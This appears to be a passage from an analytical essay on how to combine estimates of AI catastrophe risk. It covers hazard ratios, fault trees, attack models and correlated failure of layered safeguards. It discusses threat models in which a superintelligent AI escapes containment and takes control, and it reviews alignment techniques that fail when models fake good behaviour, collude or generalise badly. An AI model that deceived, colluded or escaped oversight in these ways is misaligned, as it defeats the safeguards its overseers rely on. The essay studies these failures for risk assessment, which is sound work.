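Gan's two terms are based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state risks and step risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, because the danger accumulates for as long as humanity is vulnerable to them. It classes the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk, because the danger spikes around one event. Afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or the new system may be able to prevent others. Gan instead divides the step into many small steps spread over the takeoff.

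*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) still treats the launch as a single event. The chance that it ends in disaster falls as safety work advances, while people continue to die of ordinary causes at a steady rate. Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery, where waiting may bring a better surgeon but each day carries a small risk of a fatal heart attack. The model applies a hazard to the wait and a single probability of failure to the launch. We could convert that probability to a value of H, but with only one exposure, there is no particular reason for a measure's hazard ratio to stay constant. Bostrom acknowledges that real development may be a gradual series of advances with no single launch, which would be closer to what Gan describes.

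### Why hazard ratios drift

Hazard ratios also change over time when some worlds are much more dangerous than others, even if the measure works equally well in all of them. Medical statisticians call the cause depletion of the susceptibles. In one of the hypothetical trials in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, a cancer treatment halves the yearly hazard for patients both with and without another illness. Patients with another illness have three times the hazard, so they die sooner, especially in the untreated group. By the fifth year, the untreated survivors are slightly healthier as a group than the treated survivors, and the overall hazard ratio has risen from 0.5 to 0.514.

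That drift is tiny because the two kinds of patient are fairly similar. The easy and hard worlds from the discussion of odds differ much more, with risks of 10% and 90%. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, the danger is spread evenly over ten years, and a measure halves the hazard in both.

| | Surviving futures that are hard, without the measure | With it | Yearly hazard without the measure | With it | Ratio |
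|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.50 |
| Year 5 | 25% | 37% | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.69 |
| Year 10 | 10% | 25% | 0.033 | 0.033 | 1.01 |

By year 10, the measure is still halving the hazard in each world, but it appears to do nothing. Without the measure, most hard futures have already ended in catastrophe and the survivors are mainly easy ones, whereas more hard futures survive with it and are still in danger. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* confirms that ratios for successive periods can vary for this reason alone, even in a randomised trial. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* shows the same process in sets of 1,000 simulated trials by tracking the share of high-risk patients left in each treatment group.

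An expert who says that a measure "halves the hazard" could therefore mean the hazard in each world, the average hazard at the start, or the total over ten years, which in this example falls by only 34%. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* recommends comparing the chances of survival at a stated date instead. In this example, the measure lowers the ten-year risk from 50% to 37%, and a second one like it would lower the risk to 23%. Halving the average hazard twice would underestimate that risk at 16%, so the forecaster has to apply both measures within each world before averaging, as with odds ratios, which are also non-collapsible.

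### Slowing down

Hazards are most useful for judging measures that change how long the danger lasts. Slowing AI development spreads the same progress over more months. In Gan's model, this leaves the step hazard unchanged but adds state hazard, because each system stays in use longer before the takeoff ends. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down therefore raises the risk of catastrophe. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power, instead of the usual 50%, would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

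If safety research works, each extra month also buys knowledge that protects everything that follows. For a short pause after which development resumes on its old path, the hazard saved per month is

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It turns negative at month 15.9 of 18. By then, the systems in use are already dangerous, and there is less hazard ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

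The benefit of a pause therefore depends on what researchers do with it. The 12-month pause in Gan's fit lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. If nobody learned anything during the pause, it would raise the risk to 75.7%. The pause's hazard ratio is 0.37 in the first case and 1.02 in the second. Multiplying either ratio by a separate ratio for safety research gives the wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about the best time to slow down. The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown, when the danger is greater and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Gan finds that an immediate pause is best if research stays equally productive and its results keep their value. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn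 at the start no longer protects the final systems, the best pause begins at month 9.2. But waiting until then reduces the risk only slightly, from 30% with an immediate pause to 27%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that keeps racing. With that rival included, some rules that lower the leading country's own risk raise the world's risk, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff and let the rival catch up when AI is most dangerous.

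Competition between companies can also make the hazard rule inaccurate within a single country. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies race for a commercial prize, and the risk is 75%. A common limit on capability research, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, lowers the risk to 5.8% alone. Requiring each company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers it to 53.6% alone. Multiplying the hazard ratios predicts a risk of 3.3% with both policies, but the model gives 4.1%.

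Although Gan built the model out of hazards, the prediction fails because the companies change their behaviour. When safety improves, racing companies raise their share of capability research from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the gain. The best common limit can also become looser as research gets safer. Multiplying the risk ratios happens to give 4.1% as well, but nothing in the model makes risk ratios multiply.

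## Modelling the routes to catastrophe instead of choosing a rule

To get the right joint risk for the racing companies, Gan had to run the model with both policies in it. Safety engineers would consider this normal. In their view, no scale is right in general, because how two measures combine depends on how the failures they prevent are connected. A forecaster should write down the routes to catastrophe, change the part of each route that a measure affects, and recalculate the total, so that the combination rule follows from the model.

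### Gates and cut sets

The traditional tool for modelling routes to catastrophe is the fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The study broke a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each one a probability, and combined the probabilities through a logical structure.

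A fault tree starts from the accident, which engineers call the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Gates connect each event to the ones below it. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and the event above an OR gate happens if any of them does. The tree stops at basic events, which are simple enough for someone to estimate. If the events below a gate are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the event above it has probability

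p₁ × p₂ × … for an AND gate, and

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… for an OR gate.

The OR formula works out the chance that none of the events happens and subtracts it from 1.

A cut set is a group of basic events that together are enough to cause the accident. It is minimal if taking away any one of them would prevent the accident. (Rothman's causal pies follow the same idea.) Every accident in the tree involves at least one minimal cut set, so preventing the accident for certain means removing at least one event from every set on the list. If the basic events are independent and no event belongs to two sets, the probability of the top event is

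1 − (1 − P(C₁))(1 − P(C₂))…

where P(C₁) is the product of the probabilities in the first set, P(C₂) is the product in the second, and so on.

This formula fails when cut sets share an event. Suppose thieves have a 20% chance of stealing a company's most powerful AI model. If they succeed, they have a 50% chance of building a devastating weapon with it and, independently, a 40% chance of losing control of it. The two cut sets have probabilities of 10% and 8%, so the formula gives 17.2%. But both sets require the same theft. The chance that at least one of the two disasters follows a theft is 70%, and multiplying this by the 20% chance of a theft gives the correct answer, 14%. Preventing half of all thefts would halve this figure, because theft belongs to both sets.

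### Two routes and four failures

The next example is a tree with no shared events, again with invented numbers. On the first route, a developer trains a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended (20%), and human oversight fails to stop it (50%). On the second, someone tries to use AI to cause mass destruction (10%), and society's defences fail (40%). All four events are independent. The misalignment route therefore has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and the misuse route 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The probability of catastrophe by at least one route is 1 − 0.90 × 0.96, or 13.6%.

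| Change | Misalignment route | Misuse route | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% | 13.6% |
| Halve misalignment | 5% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Halve oversight failure | 5% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Halve defence failure | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| Halve misalignment and oversight failure | 2.5% | 4% | 6.4% |
| Halve misalignment and defence failure | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |

A forecaster who knew only the first four totals, and not the tree, would have to use one of the rules to predict the last two:

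| Pair of changes | Tree | Adding points | Multiplying risks | Multiplying odds | Multiplying hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and oversight failure | 6.4% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Misalignment and defence failure | 6.9% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Every rule overestimates the combined risk reduction from the pair of interventions on the same route and underestimates it for the pair on different routes. Adding produces the largest error for the same-route pair and the smallest for the different-route pair.

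Misalignment and oversight failure belong to the same cut set, so halving the probability of each reduces the risk from that route to a quarter, from 10% to 2.5%. Multiplication is exactly right for the route but wrong for the total, because the forecaster multiplies 13.6% by the same ratio twice, as if better oversight also removed some of the misuse risk. Adding the two reductions is also wrong for the total. Each change alone removes half of what the misalignment route contributes, so adding them assumes that the route has been closed altogether.

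Misalignment and defence failure belong to different routes. Halving them raises the chance of avoiding the first route from 90% to 95% and the chance of avoiding the second from 96% to 98%. Multiplying the new chances gives 93.1%, which leaves a risk of 6.9%. The exact rule here is to multiply survival chances, as it was for the two independent 50% dangers. If p is the baseline and d₁ and d₂ are the separate cuts, the joint risk is

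p − d₁ − d₂ − d₁d₂/(1 − p).

The last term comes from futures that contain both dangers, where preventing catastrophe takes both measures. In this tree it is 0.1 percentage points, so the effects nearly add. For the two 50% dangers it is 25 points, so adding the effects gives a badly wrong answer. Effects therefore multiply within a route and nearly add across routes if the total risk is low.

The value of a measure also changes once another is in place. On its own, halving oversight failure cuts the total by 4.8 points, and halving defence failure cuts it by 1.8. Once misalignment is halved, the cuts are 2.4 and 1.9 points, so the two measures are much closer in value.

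Work on misalignment and oversight cannot bring the total below 4%, because it leaves another route untouched. If five independent measures each halve the misalignment route, that route falls to 0.3% and the total to 4.3%. Multiplying the total by one measure's risk ratio five times would instead give 1.5%, and subtracting 4.8 points five times would give −10.4%.

### Which tree fits the forecaster's figures?

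Many trees reproduce the forecaster's risks of 80% with neither measure, 40% with A and 48% with B. The simplest has one route with one cut set, and A and B act on different events in that set. The risk with both measures is then 24%, the same as when we multiplied the risk ratios.

If there is also a second, independent route that neither measure affects and that has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the first route must have a probability of 75%, because 1 − 0.25 × 0.80 is 80%. To match the total risk given for each measure alone, A must cut the first route to 25% and B must cut it to 35%. These are larger proportional cuts than those in the total risk. Together they bring the first route down to 11.7%, and the joint risk is 29.3%. If the second route has a 40% probability instead, A alone must close the first route completely, so B adds nothing and the joint risk is 40%.

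As the impossible 156% chance of survival showed, no tree with A and B on separate, independent routes can fit.

Modelling the routes doesn't determine which tree is right. But instead of having to choose a scale, the forecaster can look for evidence on how much of the danger neither measure can address.

### Measures that work only together

A safety technique helps only if it works and someone uses it, so a rule requiring its use doesn't help if the technique doesn't work. A fault tree represents this with an OR gate, in which oversight fails if either researchers have no working technique or the developer doesn't use one.

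Suppose that, in the two-route tree, researchers have a 10% chance of finding a technique that works, and a developer would have a 20% chance of using it. Oversight then has a 2% chance of succeeding. A research programme would raise the chance of finding a technique to 80%, and a legal requirement would raise the chance that the developer uses it to 90%.

| Measures in place | Oversight fails | Total risk |
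|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98% | 22.8% |
| Research programme | 84% | 20.1% |
| Legal requirement | 91% | 21.5% |
| Both | 28% | 9.4% |

Alone, the programme cuts the total risk by 2.7 percentage points and the requirement by 1.3, but together they cut it by 13.4. Adding or multiplying the separate effects would give a joint risk of about 19%, twice the true figure. A funder who assessed the two proposals one at a time might reject both.

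This is the same kind of gate that made effects nearly add across the two routes, but the failures here have different probabilities. When two failures are both rare, removing one prevents nearly all the accidents it would have caused, because the other seldom happens at the same time, but when both are almost certain, removing one achieves little because the other would usually cause the accident anyway. A forecaster therefore needs to know the probabilities as well as the gates.

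### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied fault trees to a scenario in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and takes control from humanity. In their model, six conditions are joined by AND, so catastrophe requires all of them. Such an AI must be possible, people must build the system that starts the process, and attempts to contain the AI must fail. Its designers must also fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing may deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

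Barrett and Baum represent each intervention as a "decision node", a box with arrows to the events it would influence. One intervention can have many arrows. Review boards that assess risky research could stop some projects from starting and require others to use containment. Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, because Barrett and Baum distinguish three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each could fail, and two periods when the failure could happen. Each arrow can have a different strength. An intervention that helps in one part of the tree can also do harm in another. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with a slowly improving AI, but enhanced humans might also build an unsafe one.

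Part of the tree has the same structure as the technique and the legal requirement. Containment of a superintelligent system fails if its developers don't use any containment OR if the system escapes. Review boards make the first failure less likely and better confinement makes the second less likely, so either intervention does little to reduce the risk if the failure it doesn't address is very likely.

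Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, so they don't have to assume that any events are independent. They also say they don't know some of the gates. For four safety measures that developers could build into an AI system, they draw a gate marked "AND/OR?". If any one measure would be enough, goal safety fails only when all four fail (an AND gate). If all four are necessary, goal safety fails when any one of them fails (an OR gate).

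Uncertainty about which gate applies can matter more than any of the probabilities. If each measure independently fails half the time, the AND gate gives a 6% chance of overall failure and the OR gate gives 94%. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate. At even odds, the overall chance of failure is 50%, although neither version gives a figure near 50%. Gates are also easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, then restate this with "and" in the next sentence.

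### SaferAI's attack models

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put numbers on trees of this kind. The methodology comes from the research organisation SaferAI and covers one scenario at a time, such as a criminal group extorting money from small businesses. The expected yearly harm in a scenario is the product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

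The probability of success is calculated from a tree of steps joined by AND, OR and CHOICE gates. A CHOICE gate is used when an attacker can try only one of several options. A mitigation is represented by lowering one or more of the numbers in the model. A network defence might reduce the chance that one step succeeds, while police work might reduce the number of attackers.

The effects of two mitigations that act on different factors therefore multiply exactly, as long as neither changes the other factors. Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year and 1% of attempts succeed, for an average of two successful attacks a year. Halving the attempts reduces that average to one, and also halving the success rate reduces it to 0.5. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in a year falls from 87% to 63% with either mitigation and to 39% with both. This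 is the hazard rule, which here follows from the structure of the model. Multiplying the risk ratios would instead give 46% with both mitigations. Expected harms add across separate scenarios.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people may attack if attacks are more likely to succeed, an interaction their model leaves out. A defence could therefore be more valuable than the model implies. If a defence halved the success rate, and this persuaded half of the groups to give up, it would cut successful attacks to a quarter.

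The methodology allows for some dependence. If the attackers' skill affects several steps, the modeller can add it as a common cause. If several paths share a step, the modeller calculates that step once, as with the stolen model. But the formula for alternative paths assumes that they succeed or fail independently. In their own application, Murray and colleagues also chose not to use the more advanced statistical methods for linking events that have no identified common cause.

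That application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack. It breaks each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and assumes that an attack fails if any tactic fails. The tactics' probabilities of success are therefore multiplied together, so a defence that removes a third of the successes at any step also removes a third of successful attacks, unless it changes the odds at later steps.

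For each tactic, experts estimated the chance of success given that the attacker had succeeded at the previous one and had an AI system with a certain score on a test of hacking ability. Using the same AI score for many tactics accounts for some of the dependence between them. Conditioning on the previous tactic alone is enough only if success there implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier ones give no further information about the next. A defence can also change the later probabilities. If it stops mainly unskilled attackers, those who get through are more likely to succeed at every later step.

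The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they are using a modified system with public parameters. This assumption is reasonable for estimating how much AI could help criminals, but it means that a company's safeguards against misuse have no effect in the models. Anyone who wants to combine those safeguards with a network defence must first add a step to the models in which attackers try to gain access.

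Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the models, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and AI systems simulating experts gave estimates for all nine. In the ransomware model, the increase in total risk that the human experts expected from AI was sometimes more than ten times what the simulated experts expected. This gap is far larger than those between most of the combination rules, but it came mainly from estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per attack. For the probabilities of individual steps, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the humans on average. People who disagree only about the number of attackers will still agree on the percentage by which a pair of defences reduces the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but such percentage comparisons depend less on the least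 certain inputs.

### Mitigations in a Bayesian network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing mitigations separately in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Each node with incoming arrows has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. The paper uses the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The nodes include how accessible AI models are, how sophisticated the messages are and how effective the countermeasures are. Changing the countermeasures changes the probabilities throughout the rest of the network.

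Such a network can represent any joint effect, including overlap and complementarity. Suppose a phishing campaign succeeds with 40% probability against a company with no defences, 20% against one with an email filter and 24% against one that trains its staff. The network's probability table also needs a figure for companies with both defences. Subtracting both reductions from 40% gives 4%, while multiplying 40% by both risk ratios gives 12%. If training stops only messages that the filter would catch anyway, the figure is 20%. The network works equally well with any of these figures, so somebody still has to know which one is right.

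This is progress if the question is now narrow enough to test. Researchers could try out both defences on a few hundred office workers, which they can't do with two policies against human extinction. Filling in every row soon becomes impractical for larger networks, since ten defences that are each present or absent require 1,024 rows. A modeller can instead give each defence one failure rate and multiply the rates, which takes only ten numbers but brings back the independence assumption behind Bliss's rule.

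Jackson and colleagues suggest using the network to answer "what-if" questions, such as which defensive measure would reduce the risk most. Anyone doing this has to distinguish observing a defence from introducing one. Suppose half of companies are careful and the rest are careless. Phishing succeeds against 10% of the careful ones and 50% of the careless ones, an average of 30%. One monitoring tool has no effect on phishing, but 80% of careful companies have it and only 20% of careless ones do. Among companies with the tool, phishing succeeds 18% of the time. Entering "tool present" as an observation would lower the estimate from 30% to 18%, although giving the tool to every company would leave it at 30%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised mathematical methods for predicting the effects of interventions. They require the modeller to ignore the usual causes of having the tool when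 working out what would happen if everyone had it.

Jackson and colleagues criticise fault trees because their fixed structure is hard to update as AI systems change. But fault trees can be combined with Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues put fragments of fault trees inside a Bayesian network, so that the gates show how an attack works and the network handles shared causes and new evidence.

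### Routes that nobody listed

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, one of the most thorough critiques of these models, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Its authors include several people who built the models, from both the SaferAI and the Bayesian-network projects.

A model covers only the routes its builders thought of. A nuclear plant has a limited number of parts that can fail in known ways. Developers don't design an AI system part by part, and as Touzet and colleagues point out, they have no complete blueprint of how it works inside. The system may also operate in settings nobody anticipated. The workshop participants therefore suggested that many current models give only a lower bound on the risk. Some modellers include a "leak" term, a small probability that the accident happens in a way the model doesn't describe. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

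A route missing from the model affects the estimate like a route that the interventions don't touch, except that the forecaster doesn't know about it. Suppose the two-route tree omits a third, independent route with a 5% probability, which neither measure affects. The true baseline is then 17.9% instead of 13.6%, and halving both misalignment and oversight failure leaves 11.1% instead of 6.4%. The cut in percentage points barely changes, from 7.2 to 6.8, but the proportional cut is 38% instead of the 53% the forecaster would have estimated. So a model that underestimates the total risk can also overestimate the proportion of it that two measures would remove.

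The omission distorts comparisons between measures less. An independent third route that no measure affects shrinks every risk reduction in the tree by the same 5%, so their order stays the same. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that lower bounds can help compare interventions but are less suitable for showing that an AI system is safe enough to release.

### Too many connections

Adding routes and detail to a model also adds pairs of parameters that might be connected, and data on these connections are scarce. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to 45. According to the workshop paper, most current models treat parameters as independent, usually without justification. This assumption is particularly doubtful for AI, because abilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malicious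 software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

Even in the two-route tree, independence does a lot of the work. If misalignment happens in 20% of futures and oversight would fail in 50%, both could happen together in anything from 0% to 20% of futures. The total risk could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 23.2%. The figure of 13.6% depends on the assumption that oversight fails just as often for misaligned systems as for others. (Failures that share a cause, the main reason to doubt this, need a fuller treatment of their own.)

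### Opponents who adapt

A fault tree usually describes one set of routes at one point in time, but attackers and defenders respond to each other. The workshop participants saw this both within a single attack, which may last weeks, and over years as each side learns new methods.

In Murray and colleagues' example of a CHOICE gate, a thief who has broken into a company's network can get data out through a hidden internet channel or through an insider with a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure. Suppose the channel works 60% of the time and the insider 50%, so the thief picks the channel. If the company blocks the channel completely, the thief switches to the insider and the risk falls only to 50%, whereas a model that keeps the thief's choice fixed predicts that it falls to zero. Blocking only the insider achieves nothing, because the thief was going to use the channel anyway. Blocking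 both reduces the risk to zero. Because the thief can switch, the two defences cut the risk by 60 percentage points together but by only 10 and 0 points separately.

Modellers can include such responses by giving each node a separate copy for each period, so that this month's defences influence next month's attacks, or by simulating attackers and defenders as individual decision-makers. A standard Bayesian network needs the copies to represent each side reacting to the other, because it can't contain a loop. These methods add parameters, which creates more connections that somebody has to estimate or ignore.

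### Small models, and several of them

The critics' main reply to these problems is to keep models small. If modellers know little about how two parameters are connected, adding a parameter for the connection may increase the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues describe another drawback of detail. An expert who estimates the chance that a government's hackers will break into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such attempts succeed. Splitting that estimate into specific methods will miss some of the ways in, and different experts may have different methods in mind when they estimate each part.

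This partly supports the forecasters who prefer a single rule. If nobody can say anything useful about the separate routes, a tree with ten guessed probabilities isn't obviously better than multiplying two risk ratios. But even a very small tree can show whether two measures act on the same route and whether there is some danger that neither addresses. Accounting for those facts raised the forecaster's joint risk estimate from 24% to 40%.

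The workshop paper also recommends building several models with different structures and comparing the results, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Two models may give different estimates of the total risk but both show that one intervention helps more than another, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know. Similar results are weaker evidence if the models share an assumption, such as that safeguards are independent, because the results could then all be wrong for the same reason.

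When weather forecasters combine the results of several models, they can give more weight to those that have predicted well. There is no record of AI catastrophes to score models against, so the weights have to come from judgement. Whatever the weights, the forecaster should apply both measures within each model before averaging, as with the easy and hard worlds. Giving equal weight to the three trees for A and B, with 0%, 20% and 40% for the routes that neither measure affects, produces a joint risk of 31%. Each measure alone has the same effect in all three trees, which differ only in the danger that neither measure reaches. Research on that danger would therefore narrow the range more than better estimates of A or B.

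## When safeguards fail for the same reason

Multiplying the risk ratios for A and B gave the forecaster a joint risk of 24%, which is right only if the two measures fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail together for one underlying reason. Much of the disagreement about how to combine safety measures is about whether independent or common-cause failure describes AI better.

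Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much correlation between failures matters. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, because nine of the ten techniques then add no protection.

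### Swiss cheese and shared holes

Defence in depth is the engineering practice of stacking several protections in case some of them fail. Nuclear plants, for example, have surveillance systems and emergency plans as well as dependable equipment. The psychologist James Reason pictured such layers as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

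Dung and Mai looked for shared holes in seven alignment techniques. Three of them train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI system rates them against written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. The other four are more varied:

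- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

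They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and they chose seven that might affect many techniques at once. Developers may find a technique too costly to use. AI capabilities may become extreme or leap ahead suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or several models may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in many other areas. Judging a piece of work may be about as hard as producing it, which makes feedback unreliable. Finally, a model may generalise dangerously from its training to new situations.

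In the table, "yes" means a technique is prone to the failure mode, and "mixed" means Dung and Mai's table conflicts with their text.

| Technique | Cost | Capability leaps | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
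| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | mixed | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | mixed | mixed | no | no | yes |

The disagreements between Dung and Mai's table and their text matter for the two techniques that look best. In the table, they mark Scientist AI as unclear on capability leaps, but in the text they call such leaps a failure mode, since a very capable system without goals could still manipulate people or help someone misuse it. They mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in the table, but warn in the text that AI systems working on separate subtasks may be prone to both.

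The three feedback techniques are cheap and already fit the way companies train models, but they share five failure modes, so a company that stacks them gets much less protection than the number of layers suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate may expose a deceptive model, and representation engineering withstands most of the conditions that defeat debate. Only bad generalisation defeats both. (One sentence in the paper says deception is the only weakness of representation engineering, but the table and detailed analysis both add bad generalisation.) Nobody has yet shown that developers can build debate into a leading AI system, let alone combine it with representation engineering.

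By the same marks, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure mode. They still may not be independent, because the conditions that defeat them can arise together. A race between companies could make developers unwilling to pay for Scientist AI and leave them too little time to notice the deception that defeats representation engineering. Techniques that do share a failure mode may not always fail together, since either might still work under that condition.

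Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They cover a sample of techniques and failure modes and attach no probabilities to them. They leave out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which they consider promising additions because these measures work so differently from the techniques in the sample.

### Between one in ten billion and 10%

For two safeguards, one extra number is enough to replace the assumption of independence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the formula. If the safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both fail with probability

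p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to fail together.

In the forecaster's estimate, safeguard A misses 50% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and safeguard B misses 60%. With both in place, the risk is 24% if their failures are uncorrelated. Each 0.1 of correlation adds about two percentage points, so a correlation of 0.4 raises the risk to 31.8%. The highest correlation these failure rates allow is 0.82, which raises it to 40%.

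Correlation raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the safeguards are reliable. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.4 raises their joint failure rate from 1% to 4.6%, whereas the same correlation added only a third to the forecaster's risk. The second safeguard is still worth having, because it cuts the failure rate by more than half, from 10% to 4.6%. The formula applies to safeguards that work in parallel on the same case. If one safeguard changes the input to the next, their separate failure rates no longer describe how they perform together.

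Reliability engineers use a simple model for larger stacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls the beta factor the standard treatment of common-cause failure. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that takes out the other components too. Let c be the probability of that common cause, and let a be the probability that a layer fails by itself when the common cause is absent. The probability that all n layers fail is

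c + (1 − c)aⁿ.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same formula for questions that every model gets wrong. Adding layers shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change the first. If each layer fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, c is 1%.

| Layers | Independent | 1% of failures shared | 10% shared | 50% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
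| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.82% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 5.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

When 10% of failures are shared, the first extra layer reduces the risk substantially, but the fourth barely changes it. Even if only 1% of failures are shared, ten layers all fail together ten million times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A company with three layers and 10% of failures shared could add seven more layers and still face a 1% risk. If it instead kept three layers and halved the probability of the common cause, the risk would fall to 0.57%.

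The 1% floor is fixed only because the common cause defeats every layer in the model. Dung and Mai's table suggests that real causes defeat only some layers. Deception, for example, may defeat the feedback techniques but not debate. If a company adds one layer that still works 80% of the time when the common cause occurs, the floor falls to 0.2%.

### Hidden difficulty

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a part, a designer or a single point of breakdown. The software researchers Eckhardt and Lee showed that it is enough for some problems to be harder than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write, defend and test software, and states the result as

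P(both fail) = (average failure rate of the first) × (average failure rate of the second) + covariance.

The covariance measures how far the two failure rates rise and fall together from one situation to another.

The earlier example of easy and hard futures, where alignment and oversight tended to fail together, was a mild case of this. In a stronger case, two safeguards each fail 10% of the time in an easy world and 90% of the time in an equally likely hard one. If they fail independently within each world, both fail 1% of the time in the easy world and 81% in the hard one, an average of 41%. Assuming they were independent overall would still give 25%, and the 16-point difference is the covariance.

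If the first of these safeguards fails, the second fails 82% of the time instead of 50%. Assigning them to separate teams with no contact would not change this, because the safeguards are already independent within each world.

Unlike in the beta-factor model, the risk here has no fixed floor, but it falls slowly because each new layer removes only a tenth of the remaining risk in the hard world. Ten such safeguards would all fail together 17% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent.

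As Ghanem notes, the covariance can't be negative if both safeguards do worse as difficulty rises. But what is hard for one method may not be hard for another. If the second safeguard instead fails 90% of the time in the first world and 10% in the second, the joint failure rate is 9% in both, far below the 25% expected if the failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller proposed seeking this negative covariance in software by forcing teams to use different methods. For AI, this would mean pairing safeguards that do poorly in different cases, such as one that works poorly on deceptive models and another that works poorly on ambiguous instructions.

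### Programs written apart

Nobody can count joint failures across many AI catastrophes, but researchers have counted them in software for decades. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of the same program, and the versions vote on each answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

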